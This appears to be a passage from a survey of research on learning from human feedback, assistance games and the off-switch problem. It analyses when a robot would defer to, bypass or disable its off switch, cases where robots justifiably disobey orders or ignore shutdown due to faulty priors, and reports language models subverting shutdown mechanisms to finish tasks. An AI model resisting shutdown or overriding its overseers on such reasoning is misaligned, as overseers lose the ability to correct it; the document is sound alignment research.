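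With the simpler algorithm, SABL, the dog learned a completely correct policy in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two algorithms that treat feedback as numerical reward. This version of SABL assumed that trainers praise and scold equally readily, which makes silence uninformative, so its advantage came from treating presses as labels. The evidence that learning from silence helps comes from the other volunteer study, in which 26 people finished training at least one dog. I-SABL reached a fully correct policy in significantly fewer steps than SABL. Most sessions in that study came from people who mainly praised, which favours I-SABL.

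The same studies give a rough idea of how often people make mistakes. About 8.5% of the volunteers' explicit feedback was wrong, as was about 3.4% of the workers' in one of the paid studies, so C in Griffith and colleagues' terms was around 0.92 and 0.97. The right answer was obvious in this task, and some of the errors came from pressing the wrong button by accident.

### Praise for improvement

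All of these models assume that people judge a given action in a given situation the same way every time. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) showed that they don't. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without walking on green ones. Some participants had a "bad" dog that walked straight across the green, some an "alright" dog that took a detour, and some a "good" dog that took the shortest permitted route. After two rounds of its usual behaviour, every dog took the same detour. Participants rated each step from −50 to 50.

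| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating of the detour's first step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The same step earned praise from people whose dog had been bad and criticism from everyone else. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback follows the *advantage function*, which measures how much better an action is than the learner's current behaviour:

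$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Q is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action a and then behaves as usual, and V is the total it can expect if it behaves as usual from the start. In the coffee example, the careful owner scores the short path at −4 and the long path at −2. Suppose a middle path scores −3. If the robot always takes the short path, trying the middle one has an advantage of +1 and deserves praise. Once the robot has settled on the long path, the middle one has an advantage of −1. The long path starts with an advantage of +2, which shrinks to zero as the robot adopts it. This shrinking advantage could explain why trainers in several earlier studies gave less feedback as training went on, although tiredness could too, and participants in Sophie's Kitchen gave increasing feedback for most of their sessions.

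The dog experiment only partly fits this theory. When a dog that was already "alright" took the detour, it was repeating its past behaviour, so the step had zero advantage, yet people rated it clearly below zero. They seem to have compared the dog partly with its past behaviour and partly with what they wanted it to do.

The algorithm built on this idea, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH), uses the feedback f directly to change the robot's policy. If ψ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy π, each update is

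$$\Delta\psi = \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\psi \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Praise makes the action more likely and criticism makes it less likely. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, these updates lead to a policy that no small change can improve. People can only approximate the advantage, because they must guess the robot's policy from its behaviour.

One of COACH's developers used it to train a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that used camera images to choose a new action every 33 milliseconds. The robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. Ordinary feedback mostly affected the last second or so of behaviour, but a special +4 reward affected the last several minutes. To teach the robot to drive to a cylinder, the trainer led it there with the ball and then used the +4 reward to reinforce the whole trip.

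TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but not the two that combined several skills, and it tended to forget what it had learned. In one test, the trainer used many quick rewards to teach the robot to stay still near the ball, and TAMER added them together into a strong signal. Later, when the robot correctly stayed still, the trainer gave it a single "good". This praise was much weaker than the model had predicted, so the predicted value of staying still fell and the robot drove off. MacGlashan and colleagues constructed this case to expose the problem, but the failure follows directly from treating praise as a fixed quantity. Their test of COACH was also narrow, because it used a single expert trainer.

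### Incentive or message

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues asked the more basic question of whether people use rewards as incentives or as messages. A biscuit can give a dog a reason to behave well in order to get more biscuits, or it can tell the dog that it has just done the right thing. The two uses often lead to the same behaviour, but they lead to different behaviour when a task has several steps, because rewarding each good step can create a *positive reward cycle*, a loop of actions that the learner can repeat for a net gain in reward.

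Suppose the coffee robot needs three steps to deliver the cup, and the owner gives +1 for each step forward and −0.5 for each step back. With a discount factor of 0.9, going straight to the owner earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Stepping forward and back forever earns about 2.89, so a robot that maximises praise will never deliver the coffee. A robot that treats each signal as a judgement of the step just taken will deliver it. An owner who thinks of praise as an incentive could remove the loop by penalising backward steps by more than 1.11, or by praising only the delivery.

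Ho and colleagues used such loops to find out which theory of teaching people hold. In one set of experiments, participants rated individual actions by virtual dogs. In another, they trained a single dog programmed to improve over time. In a third, they interactively taught learning algorithms, some built to maximise reward and others to interpret it as a message. In all three, people showed a strong bias towards using rewards as messages. An earlier report, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), had reached the same conclusion from two experiments.

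This is good evidence against the approach used in Cobot and Sophie's Kitchen, where the learner tries to collect as much human reward as possible, but it is less useful for choosing among the alternatives. Policy shaping and I-SABL both treat feedback as a message about the correct action, but a message can also be about improvement, as in MacGlashan and colleagues' experiment. The preference for messages extends beyond training dogs and robots. *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference* reports that people expect a harmless punishment with a clear message to work as well as a harmful one, and sometimes prefer it. In later research on teaching, the robot's model of a person includes that person's wish to be understood.

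### Scores and progress reports

More recent studies have tried other signals. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used facial reactions instead of buttons, while Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, asked people to estimate how much of a task a robot had completed, from 0 to 100. In one of their experiments, 18 people gave progress estimates and another 18 gave ordinary quality scores for the same recordings of a robot making tea. These were the average ratings at the final step:

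| What the robot did | Progress | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Made no mistakes | 91.5 | 95.1 |
| Dropped the cup onto the table but finished | 89.0 | 62.7 |
| Stirred without picking up the stirrer | 61.3 | 23.1 |
| Forgot the stirrer, then went back for it | 94.1 | 82.0 |
| Dropped the cup at the start and carried on | 23.4 | 91.0 |

The last row shows a serious weakness of moment-by-moment scores. The robot lost the cup at the beginning, but people gave it 91 because its final movements looked fine. Using this score to rate the whole task would badly mislead a learner, whereas the progress estimate shows that the task failed.

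People also agreed more closely about progress than about quality. When the robot dropped the cup at the start, the standard deviation between people averaged 15.6 for progress and 28.3 for quality. The difference was smaller for the other flawed recordings, and for the two involving the stirrer it fell just short of statistical significance. In a separate experiment with 40 people, estimating progress took no more time or effort than giving scores.

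But a progress estimate leaves out much of what a robot needs to learn about unstated values, such as how people want it to handle a cup. When the robot dropped the cup onto the table and still finished the tea, the progress estimate was almost the same as in the flawless recording, while the quality score fell by about 32 points.

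## Uncertainty about human goals as a safety proposal, 2011–2018

If a robot misjudges how its owner wants a cup handled, the owner can switch it off. In the 2010s, researchers who worried about much more capable machines asked what would happen if people couldn't switch them off. Norbert Wiener had warned in 1960 that people who cannot interfere with a machine had better be sure they have given it the right purpose. People often get the purpose wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a vacuum robot that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so its best strategy is to keep dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. The paper proposes a machine that doesn't assume it knows its purpose and keeps learning about it from people.

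Daniel Dewey had already described such a machine in *Learning What to Value* (2011). He argued that an ordinary reinforcement learner pursues its reward signal, which may differ from whatever its designers wanted the signal to encourage. Dewey's agent instead considers many possible *utility functions*, each of which scores a complete future, and picks the action with the highest average score:

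$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_h P(h \mid a) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\,U(h)$$

Here h is a possible future, including everything the agent will have observed by the end of it. P(U | h) is how probable the utility function U would be given those observations.

Suppose the coffee robot thinks its owner is equally likely to be careful or indifferent. A careful owner scores the short path at −4 and the long path at −2, while an indifferent owner scores them at −1 and −2. The short path averages −2.5 and the long path −2, so the robot should take the long path. But Dewey's agent also considers futures in which it asks first. If the owner answers truthfully, the robot can take the long path for a careful owner and the short path for an indifferent one, which averages −1.5. Asking therefore raises the average by half a point, although nobody programmed the robot to ask questions.

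Dewey left open where the utility functions and their probabilities should come from. In *The Value Learning Problem* (2016), Nate Soares framed this as the research problem of building a system that learns what its operators value and acts on it. Greater intelligence alone would not solve it, because a system could understand what its designers meant and still pursue the goal they programmed. Soares considered training on labelled examples, but pointed out that examples can leave important questions open. If the laptop always sits on a stack of papers, a system cannot tell from any number of coffee trips which of the two the owner is protecting. He suggested that a system should notice such ambiguities and ask about them.

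Stuart Russell, who had posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, condensed the approach into three principles in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) restate the principles in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. The machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out unsure what they are, and treat human behaviour as the ultimate evidence about them.

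### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had by then given these ideas a mathematical form. They called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and later researchers usually call it an *assistance game*. It has two players, a human H and a robot R, and eight elements:

| Element | Meaning | In the coffee task |
|---|---|---|
| S | States of the world | Positions of the arm, cup and laptop |
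| A^H | The human's actions | Pushing the arm, carrying a cup |
| A^R | The robot's actions | Moving its joints |
| T | Probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | How the arm moves when the owner pushes it |
| Θ | Possible reward parameters θ | Careful (−1, −3) or indifferent (−1, 0) |
| R | Reward for a state and pair of actions, given θ | The penalties for length and for endangering the laptop |
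| P₀ | Probabilities of the starting state and θ | Even odds on each kind of owner |
| γ | Discount factor | How much less later rewards count |

The game begins with a random draw of a starting state and a value of θ. Both players know the probabilities, but only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the current state, choose their actions, observe each other's choice, and earn the same reward. The robot must choose its actions using only the history of states and actions, so it can't infer θ from the rewards it earns.

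The shared reward fixes a flaw in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. A robot that inferred from a person's morning behaviour that the person wants coffee, and adopted that reward function as its own, would try to get coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot's objective is always to maximise the human's reward. Learning that the person wants coffee changes only the robot's estimate of θ, and therefore how it can best help.

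It also gives both players reasons to communicate, since the human gains if the robot learns θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore treat the human as a player with a strategy, whereas earlier models of assistance treated the human as part of the environment.

Games with private information are usually very hard to solve, because each player must reason about everything the other may have seen. An assistance game is easier, because the only private information is θ, which the human knows and the robot doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator who sees what both players see, but not θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule, such as "push the arm away if you are careful, and do nothing if you are indifferent". The coordinator's problem is then a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a standard problem in which a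 single decision-maker can't see part of the state. The hidden state is the pair (s, θ), so the number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible values of θ.

In such a problem, the best action depends on the past only through the current belief about what is hidden, so some optimal pair of strategies uses only the current state and the robot's belief about θ. For example, a coffee robot that assigns a 77% probability to its owner being careful does not need to store whether that belief came from one long trip or from several ambiguous remarks.

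The result is limited because these problems are still hard to solve in practice and because the coordinator requires both players to follow a plan made in advance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person this way.

### Deriving the off-switch game

A robot with a fixed goal may have a reason to disable its off switch, even if nobody gave it an instinct for self-preservation. As Russell put it, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. In 2015, Soares and colleagues tried to remove this reason by adjusting the robot's utility function. At best, they could make it indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off. They used the word *corrigible* for machines that let people correct them or shut them down.

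In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) showed how a robot's uncertainty about what an action is worth to a human can give it a reason to keep its off switch. In their model, the robot is considering one action, worth U to the human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or defer, which means announcing the action and letting the human allow it or press the switch.

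Suppose the robot thinks that U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4:

| | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect human | +10 | 0 | 6 |
| Leave it to a switch that trips at random 40% of the time | +6 | −6 | 1.2 |

A perfect human stops the robot as often as the random switch does, but only when the action is bad. The robot therefore has a reason to preserve a switch that a sensible person controls and to bypass a faulty one.

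With a perfectly rational human, this holds for any belief. The robot's incentive to defer is

$$\Delta = E[\max(U, 0)] - \max(E[U], 0)$$

For any U, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0. Its average is therefore at least as large as the value of acting or of switching off, so Δ is never negative. Δ is positive if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. A robot that is 99% sure the action is good still prefers to defer, but it gains only 0.1, compared with 4 in the table.

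Now suppose that the human makes the wrong decision with probability e. Deferring is then worth

$$0.6 \times 10(1-e) - 0.4 \times 10e = 6 - 10e$$

This falls below 2, the value of acting, once e exceeds 0.4, which is also the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. When a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, a robot that leans towards acting should defer only to people who make fewer mistakes than it would. If it is 99% sure, it should bypass anyone who errs more than 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence, and give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool.

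People don't make all mistakes equally often, though. A noisily rational person errs mainly when little is at stake. For this case, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, found the exact threshold when the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. With β measuring the person's reliability, the robot defers if and only if

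$$|\mu| \le \frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}$$

If μ is 2 and σ is 10, a β of 0.04 is enough for the robot to defer. If the robot then learns more and σ falls to 1 while μ stays at 2, β must be at least 4. The robot may therefore stop deferring as it learns, even though the person is as reliable as before.

Keeping the robot permanently unsure would preserve its deference, but in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened the incentive to defer but made the robot less useful, particularly when it had many actions to choose from. They point out that the switch is the robot's only source of information in this game. With another source, a robot might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

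### When obedience costs the person value

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders and can learn from all of them. If the person giving the orders is perfectly rational, the best robot always obeys. Otherwise, a robot that works out what the person wants and acts on that can do better than an obedient one.

In the coffee task, a careful owner with β = 1 will mistakenly order the short path on about 12% of trips. Obeying such an order loses the owner 2 points. A robot that has become sure the owner is careful would take the long path on every trip, disobeying about 12% of orders and gaining the owner an average of about 0.24 points per trip.

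The gain depends on the robot having the right features. Suppose there are paths of length 1, 2 and 3, only the shortest passes the laptop, and the robot measures only length. The owner orders the path of length 2, the shortest one that avoids the laptop. If length were all that mattered, the best path would be either the shortest or the longest, so the robot will treat this order as a mistake however often the owner repeats it. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots that lacked relevant features disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than they would have by obeying every order. Robots with irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but eventually got the full benefit of acting on their own estimate of what the owner wanted.

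Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few. They also suggest a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first few orders, ten in their simulations, and checks whether it would have chosen each ordered action based only on what it inferred from that order. If it would often have acted differently, it probably lacks a feature and should keep obeying.

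The test relies on a robot that has no prior and uses whichever weights make the orders most probable. It will follow the first order it gets if some set of weights could justify that order. Its choices also don't depend on guessing β correctly, because a wrong β only rescales the estimated weights. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that designers should err on the side of obedience for now.

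### When the robot's beliefs are wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that a robot can ignore human orders if a programming error corrupts its reward model. In his game, a safe action is worth 1 to the human. A risky action is worth 2 if θ = 0 and −50 if θ = 1, and the two values of θ are equally likely. In one case in ten, a sign error in the robot's program makes it value the risky action at either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the robot chooses the risky action whatever the human orders, and it ignores an order to shut down partway through.

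The robot is faulty and θ = 1 in 5% of games, and these games contribute −2.5 points to the average score. Even if every other game earned the maximum of 2 points, the average would be −0.6, so this robot isn't worth using whatever strategy the human follows.

Carey's worked games all use the sign error, but he notes that a wrong prior could have the same effect. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the action is bad 40% of the time, but the designer has made the robot 99% sure that it's good. The human errs 2% of the time, and the robot knows this. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and deferring 9.7, so it acts, even though acting is actually worth 2 and deferring 5.8.

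The obvious fixes have problems too. Hard-coding the robot to obey a shutdown command restores a positive average of 0.9, until the robot finds a way to avoid situations where the human can give the command. A large reward for shutting down makes even a robot that works correctly shut down and do nothing useful. Making the reward for shutdown exactly equal to what the robot would otherwise have expected works if avoiding the button slightly reduces the robot's reward, but fails if avoiding it slightly increases that reward.

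One reply to Carey, in the LessWrong text of *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, is that every method can fail if implemented wrongly, although some are more fragile than others. This is true, but as Carey argues, an off switch is meant to work when everything else has failed, so it shouldn't depend on the same prior and reward model that may have caused the failure. He recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that the rest of the system has no incentive to disable. He thinks it feasible to describe such a system within the assistance-game framework.

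Another reply is that a robot is sometimes right not to defer, as with the toddler. Neth (2025) answers in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that this is reassuring only if the robot has a sensible prior. The proposal's appeal was that designers wouldn't need to write down the correct reward function, but writing down the correct prior is presumably just as hard.

Neth's main example, adapted from Russell, is an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its user. It treats the booking's value to her as equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking a perfectly reliable user is worth 40.5. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant does better to book without asking. It would still be willing to hear her answer if it could then ignore it. Neth concludes that wanting information from people is different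 from deferring to them.

The margin is so thin because the worst outcome in this example is mild. Suppose instead that an action is worth +10 with probability 0.99 and −1,000 with probability 0.01. Acting is worth −0.1 on average, and deferring to a human who never errs is worth 9.9. The robot should defer even to someone who errs almost half the time. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) shows that small changes to three assumptions (a single round, a rational human and free feedback) can remove the incentive to defer. It also suggests that nearly corrigible behaviour might still prevent the worst catastrophes, which fits this example. That protection works only if the robot considers the catastrophe possible, and Carey's faulty robot does not.

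### Private information and groups of robots

The off-switch game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption. In their example, a person wants to delete some files and knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant doesn't know this, but it knows whether its code is of the old or the new type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

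| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always defers, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of 1. The average rises to 7/4, higher than under any other plan, if the assistant runs old code without asking and defers only about new code. The best assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking the person, even though the person makes no mistakes and shares its goal.

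Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer if the person's information covers its own. When that coverage is incomplete, giving the person more information or the assistant less can make the assistant defer less often.

Having several robots creates another gap. Agrawal and colleagues show that robots that would each defer when alone may not defer as a group. Deference carries over to the group if the value of two robots' actions is the sum of their separate values, but it can fail under several other ways of combining the actions.

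### Uncertainty or a strict priority

Some recent work does not rely only on uncertainty about goals to make an agent defer. *The Oversight Game* (2025) treats the off-switch game as a special case of a longer game, in which an agent learns from its rewards when to act and when to ask. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives an agent five objectives: deference, keeping the switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself. It ranks them strictly, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh the safety objectives. The paper proves that such an agent defers in a single round of Garber and colleagues' game. It also puts an upper bound on the probability of a safety violation over many rounds, even if the agent has learned each objective only approximately.

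Benavoli and colleagues combine both approaches. They prove that if people make mistakes, a robot must represent its uncertainty about what people want in order to remain under their supervision. But Benavoli and colleagues also want the shutdown command to take strict priority over the task. They start from a theorem by Elliott Thornley. As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) presents it, an agent that satisfies certain assumptions will reliably prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without the press, and will reliably cause the press if it has the opposite preference.

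Benavoli and colleagues reach the same conclusion by assuming that the person's preferences about the shutdown instruction and about the task are independent. They propose making the preference about shutdown depend on what the person says, so that "shut down" means the person now prefers shutdown. Giving shutdown commands strict priority keeps a bad prior about the task from overriding them. However, the robot would also obey mistaken commands, and it must still recognise the command correctly.

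The problem has already appeared in language models. Benavoli and colleagues describe experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which models including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. These experiments don't test the assistance-game proposal, since the models do not explicitly maintain a belief about a person's reward function. Neth makes the related point that nothing in the design of such models obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility.

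Other researchers still look for the answer in how the robot interprets people. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) studies a person and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. Both shapes need a block at the side of the current stack, but for one of them the next block could equally well go on top. Suppose the person wants the other shape, and the robot initially gives it probability b. After seeing the person place a block at the side, an ordinary inverse reinforcement learner can raise that probability to at most 2b/(1 + b), even if it models the person as perfectly rational.

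If b is below one-third, the result stays below one-half, so the robot finishes the wrong shape whatever the person does. The robot fails because it wrongly assumes that the person is only building, and this can happen without a bug or an extreme prior. If it assumes instead that the person chose the block partly to inform it, the same move can reveal the goal at once. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this works for a class of games in which each goal has some action that can identify it.

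## People who teach and robots that expect teaching, 2016–2026

The robot in Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block task built the wrong shape because it assumed that the person was only building, not teaching. Most methods of learning from demonstrations similarly assume that the person is only doing the task. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved in 2016 that an expert who only does the task is not always the best teacher, even when the robot makes this assumption.

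In their example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Only the person knows θ, which is between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

An expert who ignores the robot makes two of whichever item is worth more, and has a reason to make one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5. A robot that expects an expert therefore learns which item the person prefers, but not by how much. After seeing two staples, it treats every θ below 0.5 as equally likely and makes 90 staples. If θ is actually 0.49, this is a poor result:

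| The person makes | Value | The robot then makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The person gives up 0.02 but gains about 4 points overall. In general, two staples yield a total of 92(1 − θ), two paperclips yield 92θ, and one of each yields 51. One of each is best when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. The robot's responses are still best when people behave this way, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

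If all values of θ are equally likely, only 11% of people fall in that range, and teaching raises the average total over everyone from 69 to just 69.3. The example proves that expert demonstrations can be suboptimal, but it doesn't show that the loss is usually large.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for a larger effect in a simulated navigation task. A simulated person steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the game. The robot then starts from a random place and steers itself, using maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning to estimate the rewards. The expert goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns where that spot is and little else. An *instructive demonstration* is instead the path ξ that maximises

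$$\theta \cdot \phi(\xi) - \eta\,\|\phi_\theta - \phi(\xi)\|^2$$

Here φ_θ is the average features the robot would expect from someone with weights θ, and η sets how much teaching matters relative to earning reward along the way. In the paper's example, the instructive path visits both high-reward areas instead of one. Over 500 random sets of weights, robots that saw instructive demonstrations estimated the rewards more accurately and lost less reward afterwards.

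The benefit also depended on how reliable the robot expected the person to be, and it was greatest between the extremes of random and perfect behaviour. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, and one that expects perfection learns little because many different weights have the same best path. The teacher in these tests was a program that knew exactly how the robot learned, which no real owner knows.

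### Pedagogic people and pragmatic robots

A person acts *pedagogically* by choosing actions partly for what the robot will learn from them. A robot is *pragmatic* if it allows for this when interpreting the person's actions, and *literal* if it assumes the person is only doing the task. The word "pragmatic" comes from the study of language. For example, someone who hears that "some of the guests left" usually concludes that others stayed, because the speaker could have said "all".

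A pedagogic person has to predict how the robot will interpret an action, but a pragmatic robot's interpretation depends on what the person predicts. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, avoided an endless regress by borrowing an idea from research on human teaching. They looked for a way of acting and a way of interpreting that fit each other:

$$\pi_H(a_H \mid s, b, a_R; \theta) \propto e^{\beta Q(s,\, b,\, a_H,\, a_R;\, \theta)}$$

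$$b'(\theta) \propto \pi_H(a_H \mid s, b, a_R; \theta)\, b(\theta)$$

The first line is the noisily rational model, and the second is Bayes' rule. The important difference from earlier methods is that Q, the total reward the team can expect, depends on the robot's belief b. An action that corrects a mistaken belief has a high Q because the robot will be more useful afterwards, so the person has a reason to teach even if they don't care about teaching for its own sake. Since Q depends on the updated belief b′ and b′ depends on Q, the algorithm solves both together, working backwards from the last step.

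Fisac and colleagues tested this in ChefWorld, a simulated kitchen. In one game, the person wants soup, but the robot's best guess is salad, which needs spinach. The person takes the same actions with a literal robot and a pragmatic one, and waits on the second turn. The literal robot learns too little from the wait and fails to make the soup. The pragmatic robot infers that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so it switches to soup.

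With four possible recipes, the chance of cooking the right one was:

| Person's reliability | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

The pragmatic robot had a considerable advantage in this test because the simulated person behaved exactly as the robot's model assumed and always knew what the robot believed. Real people might also settle on a different code from the one the robot expects. If a person has a red button and a blue button, pressing red could mean "fetch the red object", but a pair who both took it to mean "fetch the blue object" would do just as well. Fisac and colleagues point out that people usually converge on the obvious convention, but their mathematics doesn't select it.

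These games were also slow to solve. The 2016 method imagined a coordinator who gives the person a complete rule, with one action for every possible θ. The number of options at each step is then

$$|A^H|^{|\Theta|} \times |A^R|$$

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) studies a kitchen where each player can add bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing. The coordinator has 4² × 4 = 64 options with two recipes and more than four million with ten. Malik and colleagues realised that most of these aren't worth considering. Because the person already knows θ, the algorithm can directly work out their best reply to any plan the robot might follow, so it only has to search the robot's four actions.

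They proved that this shortcut still finds the best solution, and it made exact methods faster by several orders of magnitude. It also works when the person is noisily rational. In the larger games they could now solve, simulated people sometimes chose an action that was worse for the recipe because it was a better signal of what they wanted, and the robots earned more reward by understanding that signal.

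### When people aren't teaching

A pragmatic robot can read too much into behaviour that wasn't meant as a lesson. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot learning whether it may cross some grass. The robot knows that the pavement is allowed, and thinks the grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden. If the grass is allowed, someone who isn't teaching takes either route equally often, while a teacher always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed. A pragmatic robot that sees someone take the pavement therefore concludes that the grass is forbidden, which may be wrong if the person wasn't teaching.

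After seeing a person take the pavement, a literal robot raises its belief that the grass is forbidden from 1/2 to 2/3, while a pragmatic robot becomes certain of it. If the person just happened to take the pavement, the pragmatic robot will avoid the grass for no reason.

Milli and Dragan proved that mistaking an ordinary person for a teacher is never better than the opposite mistake. Their proof ranks the four possible pairs from the highest shared reward to the lowest, allowing for ties:

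1. A teacher with a pragmatic robot
2. A teacher with a literal robot
3. An ordinary person with a literal robot
4. An ordinary person with a pragmatic robot

A pragmatic robot is by definition the best response to a teacher, so a teacher does at least as well with it as with a literal robot. With a literal robot, a teacher must do at least as well as an ordinary person, who ignores the robot. A literal robot is the best response to an ordinary person, so replacing it with a pragmatic one can't help. This ranking holds even if the person teaches imperfectly, but it doesn't settle which robot to build. The pragmatic robot still does best with people who teach, so the choice depends on how many people do.

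To test real people, Milli and Dragan reused data from 60 online participants in an experiment by Ho and colleagues. Participants crossed a grid with three colours of tile. Each colour could be safe or carry a 2-point penalty. In half of the conditions, participants earned only their own points. In the other half, they knew that a learner would see their path, and they also earned the learner's points. The robots then had to infer which colours were safe.

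As the theorem predicts, a pragmatic robot did worse with ordinary players than a literal robot did with teachers. The pragmatic robot did slightly worse than the literal one even with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. The pedagogic model fit only 70% of those people better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixed group, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot was still ahead in that simulation, so real teachers must also have differed from the model in other ways.

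A more accurate model of people's behaviour may not help a robot identify their goals. Milli and Dragan tried a model that mixed the literal and pedagogic ones. It fitted the teachers much better but did not improve the robot's guesses. They also constructed a case with nine observations in which the model that predicts behaviour better is worse at identifying goals. It gives the right goals a joint probability of 0.125, while the other model gives them 0.148. The robot wrongly assumes that both goals are equally common, and the less accurate model's error compensates for this. With the correct prior, the more accurate model would also be better at identifying the goals. This constructed case does not show that better predictors are often worse at identifying goals.

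### The limit on a literal robot

In July 2026, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac replied that literal robots have a more serious problem, which is that the ceiling on their belief can leave people unable to correct them. In the block task, each player has one block left to add, and the person moves first. The low shape needs two more blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top.

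An expert who wants the low shape always adds a side block. An expert who wants the tall shape can start with either block, and so adds a side block half the time. If the robot initially gives the low shape probability b, the ceiling follows from Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{low} \mid \text{side}) = \frac{b \times 1}{b \times 1 + (1-b) \times \tfrac{1}{2}} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

The calculation is the same as for the literal robot and the grass. With b = 0.2, the strongest evidence the person can give raises the robot's belief that they want the low shape to only 0.33, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot becomes certain they want the tall shape and adds the side block, so someone who wants the low shape can't get it either way.

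The proposed solution needs only one round of reasoning about teaching. The algorithm imagines an expert, a literal robot that learns from the expert, and a teacher who knows how that robot responds. The real robot then interprets the person as this teacher. Crucially, the imagined robot sometimes makes mistakes. If it has b = 0.2 and its own β is 1, and if each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong block loses 1, the teacher can expect these rewards:

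| The teacher wants | Side block first | Top block first |
|---|---|---|
| Low shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the tall shape now has a reason to start on top, because the imagined robot is then less likely to make a mistake. A perfectly rational person would place a block on the side only if they wanted the low shape, so when the real robot sees this, its belief in the low shape rises from 0.2 to 1.

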